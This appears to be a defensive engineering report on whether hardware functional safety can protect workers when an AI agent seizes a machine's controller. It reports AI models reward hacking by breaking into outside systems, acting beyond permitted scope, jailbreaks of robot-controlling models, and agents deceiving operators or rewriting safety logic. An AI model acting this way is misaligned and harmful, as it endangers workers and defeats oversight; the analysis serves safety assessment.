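# Whether hardware functional safety can contain software agents that seize control of machines

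## How industrial machines are kept safe when their controls fail

Industrial machines such as robots, presses and conveyors have safety systems that work separately from the controls for their normal tasks. When a worker opens the gate in the fence around a robot, a switch on the gate detects this, a separate circuit disables the motors, and the arm stops, whatever its program was doing. Functional safety, the branch of engineering behind these systems, deals with the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly when something else has gone wrong. For decades, the problem has been a worn contact, a broken wire, a programming mistake or a worker in a hurry.

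AI agents add a case that safety engineers did not have in mind. An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. If an agent runs a machine's ordinary controller, the computer in charge of its normal work, and acts against the operators' wishes, do the safety systems still protect the people nearby? To answer this, it is enough to assume a hostile controller, meaning an ordinary controller that issues the most harmful commands it can, for whatever reason.

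Software agents are entering factories through the engineering office. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes a product, on sale since April 2026, that writes and adapts code for programmable logic controllers (PLCs, the rugged computers that run much factory equipment). It also tests the code and fixes its own compile errors, while engineers review the work. In a customer case, Siemens says the product also sets up hardware and configures drives, which control motors.

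In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) connected a language model to a small sorting machine that pushes metal discs off a conveyor by colour. The model can advise, write code, compile it and deploy it to the PLC, but an engineer has to trigger the compilation and confirm the deployment. They deliberately stopped short of a full agent because an uncontrolled action on hardware can cause physical damage. They also had to tell the model where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran, because the list of signals did not convey the layout. Without such information, a program can compile and still not match the plant. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of failure with 100 synthetic tasks in simulated plants. The benchmark scores safety violations separately from task success, and counts how often a program passes the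 checks on its form and its inputs and outputs, then fails or breaks a safety condition once the simulated plant responds.

All of that concerns honest mistakes, as does most of machine safety. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace regulator, lists programming errors, control faults, interference, mechanical and power failures, poor installation and time pressure as the usual sources of robot hazards. It also lists "unauthorized access", but this refers to a person who walks into the robot's space without knowing the dangers. ISO (2025), the international standards body, limits its robot standard ISO 10218-1 to intended use and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, although the new edition adds cybersecurity where it affects robot safety. In *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*,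 Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024) write that sabotage of a machine is a criminal matter outside the scope of safety law and standards. EU law starts to change that in January 2027.

A safety system that stops a robot arm when the gate is open may work equally well whether a software bug or a hostile agent set the arm moving. That depends on how the safety system and the controller connect to the motor.

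### Two paths to one motor

The example cell is an installation in which a six-axis robot, an arm with six joints, works inside a steel fence. The robot picks castings off a table and loads them into a machine tool. A worker puts fresh castings on the table through an opening in the fence. A light curtain, a row of light beams with a detector for each, guards the opening. Maintenance staff enter through a gate with an interlock, a switch that reports whether the gate is shut. Emergency stop buttons are beside the gate and the table. A safety controller reads the gate switch, the light curtain and the buttons. It is a separate computer that runs only safety functions and checks itself for faults. The robot controller is the cell's ordinary controller, and an agent may write programs for it. ISO (2025) covers complete installations of this kind in a companion standard, ISO 10218-2.

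The agent writes a line of code to move the gripper from the table to the machine tool at a certain speed. The robot controller calculates the angles the six joints must pass through and sends a stream of target positions to the drives, the power electronics that feed the motors. Each drive compares its target with the reading from a position sensor on the motor. It then switches current through the motor's windings in a sequence that creates a rotating magnetic field, which turns the rotor. The gears transmit the motor's torque to the arm and move it.

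Nothing along this command path checks whether the movement is sensible. If the agent replaces a sensible speed with the highest one the drives allow, or sends the arm to the table while the worker's hands are there, the command travels down the path just the same. Robot controllers do have their own speed and position limits, but a hostile controller can disregard any that are part of the ordinary software.

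When somebody opens the gate, its switch signals the safety controller directly, without going through the robot controller. Veryha's *Safe working with machines* describes one such safety controller, made by ABB, in which two microprocessors each run the safety logic in their own memory. The device compares their results and puts the system in a safe state if they differ. When the gate is open, the safety controller triggers safe torque off, a function in the drives that stops the motor from producing torque, independently of the motion software. The robot controller can keep sending target positions, but the drives cannot turn them into movement. An arm that is already moving still has momentum, so brakes and stopping distance also matter.

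The two paths meet at the drive, where the protective path overrides the other. Containment by hardware relies on this arrangement because the stop does not depend on any of the software above it.

The machine must also stay stopped until people are clear of it. OSHA describes an accident in which a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the arm struck the worker. Designers therefore add a manual reset, which a person uses to confirm that everybody has left the danger zone before the machine can restart. In the example cell, the reset belongs on the protective path. If the robot controller could issue it, an agent could restart the arm without a technician's knowledge.

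### Functions, demands and grades

A safety function is a defined action that keeps a machine in a safe state or brings it to one, such as stopping a robot when its gate opens. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the German accident insurers, ties each function to a particular hazard and divides it into a sensor, logic and an actuator. In the gate example, these are the switch, the safety controller and the torque cut-off in the drives. If any of the three fails, the function is lost.

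Designers have to judge what a safety function includes. Hauke and colleagues discuss a guard door whose opening stops five drives, only two of which endanger a person standing there. They recommend including only those two in the safety function, because each extra drive adds to the total probability of failure. The other three still stop, but "purely functionally", as part of the machine's normal behaviour. This is sensible when failures are random. But if a hostile agent has taken over the ordinary controls, those three drives may not stop, and the person's safety then depends on the designer having been right that they cannot reach the door.

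A machine's safe state is the condition in which it cannot cause the harm in question. For the example cell, this means standing still with the power off, and most machines are similar. Malm and colleagues name some exceptions, such as ventilation, firefighting and stability control, where stopping the equipment also ends the protection it provides.

A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. Demands may come every few minutes at the loading table but perhaps only twice a year at the maintenance gate. During a long gap between demands, a fault can disable the function and go unnoticed until the next test or demand. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

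Two scales grade how reliably a safety function must work. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. ISO 13849, which covers machinery, defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. Each grade applies to a single function, so a high grade for the gate interlock doesn't show that the light curtain is reliable.

To choose the PL that a function needs, a designer considers how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. Hauke and colleagues do not rely on the ordinary controls when judging that last factor. In their example, a pair of rollers cannot trap the operator's hand as long as they turn the right way, but a control fault could reverse them, so the designer must allow for the hand being drawn in.

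The same method does, however, allow the required level to drop by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for instance because the ordinary PLC is reliable and will hardly ever start a drive by mistake. This reduction has no basis if the controller is hostile, so anyone reviewing an existing machine should check whether its designer applied it.

ISO 10218-1 has separate clauses for the normal stop, the protective stop and the emergency stop. A normal stop routinely halts the machine at the end of a task, and a hostile controller can omit it. A gate switch or light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically, so no one has to notice the danger. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand. Hauke and colleagues class it as a complementary measure for when guards have failed or someone has defeated them, and they insist that it must never weaken the guards themselves. It works only if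 someone sees the danger and reaches the button in time, which is difficult when a fast arm is already moving.

### Safer design first, instructions last

Under ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk, designers should start with inherently safe design, then add guards and safety functions, and last provide information for use, meaning instructions and warnings. Hauke and colleagues accept instructions and warnings alone only in exceptional cases, where technical protection is not economically reasonable.

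They apply the order to a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. Its designer cannot reduce the energy of the knife or the force of the bar that clamps the stack, because the machine would no longer cut. The designer also cannot keep the operator's hands out altogether, because the operator has to line up the paper under the knife. But covers can close off every side except the operator's, and a mechanical link can make the clamping bar shield the knife whenever it is at rest. The resting knife then needs no safety function, but the moving knife and bar need six, all at PL e, the highest grade. One keeps the operator's hands outside the danger zone during the cut, and another interrupts the cut when a second person reaches through a light curtain.

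The order was designed for accidents, but it also ranks measures fairly well by their resistance to a hostile controller. A program cannot remove a steel cover, and a safety function holds as long as the hostile controller cannot alter or block it. Malm and colleagues, following an ISO technical report, expect cyberattacks on machines to target safeguards and only rarely inherently safe design. Information for use has no effect on anyone who ignores it. An instruction telling an agent not to exceed some speed belongs in this class, however firmly it is worded.

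Safety measures are easy to misclassify. OSHA describes two ways to make a robot safe enough to touch a worker. One is to build it with so little payload or speed that it cannot do much harm. The other is to limit a stronger robot with force sensors and safety functions. In normal operation the two may feel identical to the person beside them, but the stronger robot is gentle only because of its safety settings, which someone can change.

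Designers also use several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others still work. The layers are independent only if no single fault or change can disable more than one of them. The fence in the example cell doesn't depend on anything electrical, and neither would a mechanical stop that limited how far the arm can swing. The gate switch, the light curtain and the emergency stop buttons all report to the same safety controller and act through the same torque cut-off, so they are not independent of one another. A change to that controller's program could disable all three at once.

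The fence does not protect a technician working inside it. Studies from Sweden and Japan that OSHA cites found that many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming and maintenance, when people often work within the arm's reach. During these jobs, the robot runs in a manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the technician holds a three-position switch in its middle position. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot. OSHA adds that a safety function should monitor the robot's speed wherever safety depends on it. This monitoring is vital for a technician in the example cell, because a speed limit set only in the robot controller's own software cannot be relied on when that controller may be compromised.

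### Commanding the machine or changing its protection

If the agent in the example cell can only write robot programs, it can still wreck the castings, drive the gripper into the machine tool and throw a workpiece at the fence. But if the design is sound, it cannot keep the arm moving once someone opens the gate, because no robot program can affect the protective path.

The agent might also work on the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program and configure controllers. Manufacturers often supply one software package for both the safety program and the ordinary one. Veryha presents ABB's single engineering platform as a way to save time. Passwords and other barriers may still separate the two programs. If they do not, or if the agent has the password, it can disable the gate interlock by changing the logic so that an open gate no longer stops the machine.

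The two cases have the same robot, fence and certified performance level, and differ only in the agent's access. An assessment of a real machine therefore has to begin with the computers and project files the agent can reach and the permissions it has.

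## Deciding what an agent in control could reach and do

An assessor should base the list of the agent's access on the accounts, network connections and shared folders that exist in the plant, and note what the agent could change through each. The agent's job description is a poor guide because an agent that seizes control may not keep to it. For the example cell, the entries fall under task commands, the robot controller's program, the plant network and its engineering workstation, the safety controller's configuration, and the people who work around the robot.

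### What each kind of access allows

With task commands only, the agent chooses among ready-made actions, such as loading the next casting or returning the arm to rest. Engineers have written and tested the movements, and the agent picks their order and timing. It could load a casting into a machine tool that already holds one. It could also start a cycle just as a worker reaches towards the table, and the worker would depend on the light curtain, as in normal operation. The assessor should check what values each command accepts, because a "move" command that takes any position and speed gives the agent almost as much freedom as a programmer. If the commands are narrow, the ordinary software behind them limits what the agent can do, since the agent cannot edit it. But nobody has graded that software the way engineers grade a safety function, and a flaw in it could give the agent full access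 to the controller.

If the agent can write the robot controller's program, the assessor should assume the controller is hostile and not count limits set in its software as protection. The controller also signals to the machine tool when the arm is clear, so a false signal could start the spindle while the casting is only half clamped. If the robot program also controls the gripper and no safety function covers it, the agent could let go of a casting in mid-swing.

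On the plant network, the agent may reach equipment unrelated to its task, such as the machine tool's own controller, the conveyor that brings the castings, the next cell and the operator screens. Through the engineering workstation, it can also reach the project files that engineers load into all these controllers, and perhaps stored passwords. An agent that cannot write to a controller directly may still be able to alter its project file, and an engineer may later install the change unknowingly. The assessor can therefore no longer assess the cell in isolation. If the robot has stopped but a conveyor under the agent's control keeps feeding castings onto a full table, one of them can fall on the worker's feet.

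With access to the safety controller's configuration, the agent could disable the gate interlock, raise the speed limit that protects a technician beside the arm, or let the machine restart without a manual reset. Safety engineers already know that these controllers can be targets, because in 2017 attackers put the TRITON malware into those of a petrochemical plant. The fence, any mechanical stops, and any stop whose wiring does not run through the safety controller would still protect people. The assessor should count the configuration as reachable until someone can show what prevents the agent from reaching it.

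The list of what an agent could reach should include the people on site, because a technician can open a cabinet, turn a key or fit a bypass, which no one can do over a network. An agent that writes work orders could report the gate switch as faulty and ask for a temporary bypass. It could also ask someone to enter the cell to check a sensor, or display a message that the robot is off. None of this requires hacking skill. An agent with only task commands and a messaging account may therefore be more dangerous than one that can rewrite the robot program but cannot contact anyone.

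### Three routes to a hostile controller

A controller can become hostile when an outsider misuses the plant's own agent, when that agent pursues its task by unauthorised means, or when an agent breaks in from elsewhere. The safety functions must do the same thing in all three cases, but the attack starts from a different place.

Misuse has the longest research history. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues presented RoboPAIR, which automatically words harmful requests so that the language model controlling a robot accepts them. They tested it on a self-driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, often with a 100% success rate. The attack overcame the model's training to refuse. In 2025, several of the same researchers presented RoboGuard, which uses a second language model, shielded from the user's instructions, to turn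 general safety rules into constraints for the robot's surroundings. It then corrects plans that break those constraints. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out under attack from 92% to below 2.5%. But it is still software on the command path, so an agent that can rewrite the robot controller's program could go around it.

In a July 2026 case with no human attacker, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment. According to the research firm Forrester, the models got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI called the break-in an unprecedented cyber incident.

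OpenAI had set these models a hacking task, and at least one of them ran with weakened refusals, so the incident is weak evidence about an agent that loads castings. It does show that agents can attack a third party as a means to a goal unrelated to harming it. An agent told to raise the example cell's output also has a goal that safety stops interfere with, because production halts every time someone opens the gate.

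The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar trouble that month. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had left internet access on and switched the models' misuse filters off. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with six outside providers and got past four of the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. AISI stopped the runs after its security monitoring detected suspicious traffic. The assessor's access list should therefore include anything the agent could plausibly obtain, such as a password in a shared folder or an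 account anyone can open.

An agent that breaks in from elsewhere can attack a plant that has never used AI. Taking permissions away from the plant's own agent defends well against misuse and unauthorised shortcuts, but not against an intruder. The assessor therefore needs a second list that covers the ways in from outside, including the supplier's remote maintenance connection, the office network and any controller visible from the internet.

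### How far agents get in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on industrial equipment comes from Booz Allen, a US consultancy and defence contractor that sells cyber defence. For tests published in October 2026, it used an isolated mock manufacturing plant at its Virginia laboratory. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes hundreds of office and industrial devices arranged in layered zones like those of a working factory, with real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The testers told the models the boundaries between sections of the network, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

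The models met every objective across eight scenarios, as Townsend (2026) also reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action, so a person had agreed to the movement.

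Weak design explains much of this. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done. One gateway to the plant's supervisory software (the programs operators use to watch and command equipment) already had authenticated connections to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, so control of the gateway gave access to all of them. The model noted that it could send them real commands and at the same time "make the operator screens lie". In the example cell, a technician might look at such a screen before deciding it is safe to enter.

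Firewalls and monitoring tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. The models often found another way. One model also identified a protective relay, which trips circuit breakers when it detects an electrical fault, as critical to safety. It worked out how to pose as the relay's communication partner, which might have let it take control under the right conditions. A protective device can therefore still be exposed through its network connection.

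Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results, and one fast run does not establish a typical speed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which urges the United States to speed up AI-enabled attack and defence, reports a separate experiment in which the firm tested 18 models against a defended office network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the whole intrusion reliably, but Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, came close once the testers gave it better supporting software. So the assessor should judge the whole agent, including its tools, memory and permissions, rather than the model alone.

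AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. It publishes success rates over repeated attempts, which makes progress easier to follow. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model failed on "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computer part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

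AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run plant because AISI gave the models initial access to the network, nobody defended it, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the range contained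 no industrial equipment. But if a plant's control network can be reached from its office network, an assessor can no longer count on the office network to keep an intruder out.

Results from experiments on industrial targets are more uneven. The security firm Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also ranked among the most advanced succeeded in only 18% to 32%, and the best American model with freely downloadable weights in 5%. The models only planned the attacks, and Frenos sells security. Anthropic describes an experiment in which PNNL, a US national laboratory, gave Claude ready-made tools and had it re-create attacks on a cyber-physical model of a water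 treatment plant. PNNL estimated that the work took three hours instead of several weeks.

Taking over an unfamiliar controller can still be slow and clumsy. Researchers at Forescout, another security company, used Claude to adapt an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) from one model of WAGO PLC to another. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that the process ended up making the device unusable. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted to spy, but the effect on safety depends on the machine. A dead controller should leave the example cell at a standstill, but it could also shut off the ventilation in a tunnel.

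Even an attacker who can write to a PLC may not achieve the intended harm, because the process may not respond or the control program may overwrite the change. In *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents that already had network access to a real PLC sustained the harmful condition in a simulated process in 75 of 240 runs.

### What attackers have done in the field

In August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. Unidentified attackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers in the United States and using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The agencies wrote that AI had greatly reduced the expertise and time needed to write such scripts (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). They listed safety incidents among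 the possible consequences.

The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University reports that the campaign was mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The center adds that the attackers' tools could read and write a controller's memory, configuration and program. People appear to have run the campaign and used AI to write code, so it is evidence of AI-assisted attackers, not of an agent acting alone.

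Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, points out that the warning covers every generation of the S7 family, including the F-series safety controllers. That does not mean anyone has broken into a safety controller in this campaign, but a plant with one of these models should check whether it is exposed. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, told Greig that the agencies acknowledge that most users of exposed PLCs do not know about the exposure, because an outside supplier introduced it. The assessor's list would miss such a connection if it were based only on the plant's own network diagrams, so someone has to look for it on the equipment.

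AI has also helped an intruder search for a way into industrial systems. In May 2026, the security company Dragos described an attack on several Mexican government organisations, Pogorelec reports. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map their networks, and the AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

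Other attacks have reached the physical process. Pogorelec reports that attackers caused pressure loss and flooding at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, and that an attack disabled a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. The water attacks show that intruders can affect real equipment, but they provide little evidence of how much an autonomous agent could do without human help. In the laboratory, agents have gone from the network perimeter to a moving robot arm, but the field evidence on AI is still mostly about finding and preparing targets.

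### The missing safety system

The published descriptions of these tests do not include a working, separate safety system like the one that guards the example cell. Pogorelec's account of the Booz Allen plant mentions a protective relay, but no safety controller, gate switch or light curtain. AISI's ranges test whether a model can get through a network, and AISI reports no test of a machine's protective stop. Frenos asked for plans, and Forescout worked on the PLC itself. RoboPAIR targeted the language model that gave a robot its instructions, and its experiments did not involve a fenced industrial cell.

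Booz Allen's moving arm therefore shows that an agent can take over the command path, but not that the arm would have kept moving if someone had opened a gate. An assessor is justified in assuming a hostile robot controller, even in a plant that uses no agents. The result does not show whether the safety controller would also be compromised, so the assessor has to inspect the particular machine's connections and permissions.

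A more useful experiment would give an agent full control of the robot controller in a fenced cell, with dummies in place of people. The testers would open the gate at different moments, interrupt the light curtain and press the emergency stop, and measure how far the arm travelled each time. They would then repeat the trials with the agent on the engineering workstation. If the arm stopped in time in the first set of trials but not the second, the weakness would be the agent's access to the safety configuration, and a more reliable gate switch would not fix it.

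## Reading a safety integrity level when failures are deliberate

To judge how much protection a SIL or PL indicates against a hostile controller, the assessor has to know how engineers determine that level and which of their assumptions an agent could break.

### How a safety function gets its grade

Engineers first estimate how often a hazardous event would occur without the safety function, and decide how often they could tolerate it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter of lecture notes, describes a tank in which the pressure would exceed the design limit once every five years. If the owners can tolerate this only once in 10,000 years, the protection has to make it 2,000 times rarer. A single safety function could do this if it failed at most once in 2,000 demands, which corresponds to SIL 3. Alternatively, a function that fails at most once in 100 demands could be combined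 with a different device, such as a mechanical relief valve, that fails at most once in 20.

Engineers multiply the failure probabilities of the function and the valve, so the shared arrangement works only if the two fail independently. When the hazard starts outside the ordinary controls, engineers may also credit those controls with reducing accidents by up to a factor of ten. An assessor who assumes a hostile controller has to remove that credit. The starting estimate of once in five years also needs review if it comes from experience with equipment that nobody was trying to misuse.

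Machine builders usually score a risk to decide which SIL they need. Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026) does this for a circular saw that must stop when someone opens its door, using IEC 62061, a machinery standard based on SILs. The injury could be fatal, so it gets the highest severity rating. Lundteigen then adds 4 points for how often people are exposed, 3 because the hazardous event is "possible" and 3 because a person could rarely avoid harm. The total of 10 requires SIL 2, and ISO 13849 leads to PL d for the same saw. If a hostile controller kept the blade turning whenever someone opened the door, the event would be "very likely" and score 5, raising the total to 12 and the requirement to SIL 3. The scoring can therefore treat a hostile controller as a more frequent source of danger, but it has no score for someone altering the safety function itself.

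The grade limits how often the function may fail dangerously. If demands come less than once a year (low demand), engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function won't work when needed. If demands are more frequent (high demand), they use the number of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). In the table, 10⁻³ means one in a thousand.

| SIL | PFD, low demand | PFH, high demand | PL with the same PFH |
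|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | c up to 3 × 10⁻⁶, b above it |
| none | | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a |

Designers meet these limits with reliable parts and with diagnostics, which are automatic self-tests that find faults while the machine runs. Suppose the parts of a function fail dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If diagnostics catch 90% of these failures and stop the machine each time, the rate of dangerous undetected failures drops to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Designers can also add redundancy, a second channel (a complete path from sensor to motor) that can stop the machine if the first fails.

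### Wear, mistakes and attacks

The figures in the table mostly concern random hardware failures, which come from wear, corrosion or fatigue and occur at unpredictable times. Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026) contrasts them with systematic failures, which come from an existing fault in the design, the software or a procedure and recur whenever the same conditions arise. For example, a smoke detector in the wrong place may never detect smoke, even though nothing in it is broken.

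Manufacturers leave systematic faults out of their failure rates because they cannot know how customers will install and use a product. But Lundteigen expects these faults to cause most failures in practice. Designers try to prevent them by following rules for specification, programming and testing, which become stricter as the SIL rises. A SIL 3 certificate is therefore based on both a calculation about hardware and evidence of careful work.

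A malicious change to a safety program resembles a systematic failure, since every component works and the function still fails in the same way each time. But a programming mistake normally does harm only when the conditions that trigger it arise by chance, and an agent that knows about the mistake can create those conditions. *The Notion of Security Risk*, a book chapter on combining safety and security analysis, describes this change in stages. As long as nobody knows how to exploit a flaw, it causes harm about as often as the software runs into it by chance. Once someone has a working exploit, that frequency no longer predicts how often the flaw will cause harm.

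Even wear depends partly on what the ordinary controller does. Lundteigen calculates that a contactor, an electrically operated switch that disconnects a motor, has a mean time to dangerous failure of about 55,000 years if it operates once a day. If it operates every minute for 16 hours a day, this falls to 57 years. An agent that kept triggering stops could therefore wear out the switch far sooner than the designer expected, although operators would probably notice a machine that stopped every minute. Safe torque off in the example cell's drives is less exposed to this wear if it works electronically, without moving contacts.

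### The calculation for a single channel

The speed monitor protects a technician beside the arm by cutting the motor torque if the arm exceeds its speed limit. In this example, the monitor has one channel with a dangerous undetected failure rate, λ, of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the plant tests it once a year, so the test interval, τ, is 8,760 hours.

Right after a successful test, the function works. The probability that it has failed by a later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when the product is small. It rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ just before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

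PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Put another way, a hidden fault appears on average halfway between two tests and then disables the function for the remaining half. For the speed monitor, this gives

PFD = 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

or about one failure in 1,140 demands. Suppose that a fault in the robot controller makes the arm exceed the limit beside a technician once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Multiplying the two gives about 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events a year, or one in roughly 11,400 years.

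This PFD lies in the SIL 3 band, but SIL 3 has other requirements. Under IEC 62061, for instance, a single channel can qualify for SIL 3 only if at least 99% of its failures are either safe or detected.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault, which real tests rarely do. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), from an industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, works through a pressure protection function with three sensors and two valves. At first, the function appears to make hazardous events 777 times rarer. A stricter allowance for failures that hit several sensors at once lowers the factor to 717. Allowing for tests that miss 10% of the hidden sensor faults and 15% of the hidden valve faults lowers it to 295. The equipment never changes, so even without an attacker, a PFD depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about testing.

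### When an agent creates the demands

A rate of 0.1 demands a year describes a robot controller that makes a mistake once a decade. A hostile agent in control of the robot can drive the arm too fast whenever a technician is beside it. If the agent does this once, at a random moment, the probability that the speed monitor fails to respond is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. The equipment is as reliable as before, but the demand is now certain rather than having a one-in-ten chance of occurring in a year.

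A persistent agent has better odds. It can keep creating demands, or learn from maintenance records that the function has a fault and wait for someone to enter. Either way, it succeeds if the function fails at any time in the year and a technician is beside the arm before anyone repairs the fault. The probability that the function fails during the year is λτ, or about 1.75 × 10⁻³. This is twice the PFD because the PFD is an average over the whole year, including the months before the fault appears, whereas a persistent agent can wait for the fault.

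More demands raise the risk only up to the function's failure rate, 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which for a single channel is also its PFH. Multiplying 100 demands a year by the PFD would give nearly 9%, which is far too high because demands cannot reveal new failures more often than the function fails. A hostile controller therefore moves the function from the low-demand column of the table to the high-demand column, where the same hardware falls in the band for SIL 2 instead of SIL 3.

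For most machines, the grade already includes this correction, since IEC 62061 and ISO 13849 both use PFH. The correction matters more in process plants, where low-demand ratings are common. There, an assessor should ask for the failure rate behind the PFD and how many demands the designer expected.

Neither attack changes the safety function itself. Suppose that the agent also has a 1% chance each year of rewriting the safety program so that it ignores the arm's speed. The 1% is only an illustration, but it is almost six times the 1.75 × 10⁻³ chance of a hardware failure and more than eleven times the PFD. After the rewrite, the function fails on every demand, however good its components are. Together, the rewrite and the hardware failure give a persistent agent about a 1.2% chance each year of getting past the safety function, most of it from the rewrite.

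The hardware figures can draw attention away from this weakness. In the final version of The 61508 Association's example, the valves account for about 80% of the PFD and the safety controller for less than 0.1%. An engineer who wanted to improve the figure would reasonably spend money on better valves, but an agent able to change the controller's program wouldn't need a valve to fail.

A safety integrity level (SIL) is still useful if the agent cannot alter, block or bypass the safety function. The assessor can then use it to estimate how likely the equipment is to be broken when the agent causes a demand. The agent must also be unable to tamper with the sensor signal, because a speed monitor that gets its readings from a robot controller the agent has seized can work perfectly and still act on false numbers. If the agent can change the safety function's program, neither a SIL 1 nor a SIL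 3 function offers any protection after the change.

### Why a second identical channel does not help

A second channel greatly reduces the risk from random failures. If either channel can stop the arm and the two fail independently, the PFD is (λτ)²/3, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the speed monitor, which is more than 800 times lower than for a single channel. Real channels do not fail quite independently, because one cause, such as moisture or a bad calibration procedure, can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

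Engineers often account for shared failures with a beta factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the others. At a β of 5%, the two-channel speed monitor has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a twentieth of the PFD for one channel. With the same β and a higher failure rate, Lundteigen calculates a PFD of 4.4 × 10⁻³ for one channel and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for two. Adding a third and a fourth channel lowers it only to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, because almost all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

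A malicious change loaded into every channel behaves like a shared cause with a β of 100%. Diagnostics that compare the channels may not catch it, because two processors running the same altered program reach the same wrong answer. Doubling the speed monitor's hardware would cut a persistent agent's yearly chance of finding it broken from 1.75 × 10⁻³ to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. But when the assumed 1% chance of a rewrite is included, the total would fall only from about 1.2% to 1.0%.

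Designers can estimate β with a checklist from IEC 62061, which Lundteigen reproduces. A design earns points for precautions such as separate cables, resistance to electrical interference and designers who understand common-cause failures. None of the questions concerns who can change the software in the channels. Using different technologies in the channels, such as a programmable device in one and an electromechanical relay in the other, also earns points and would make it harder to defeat both with a single change. But it is worth only 8 points, and in Lundteigen's example a design that gets none of them still reaches 77 points and a β of 2%. A low β is therefore not evidence that the channels would withstand an attack.

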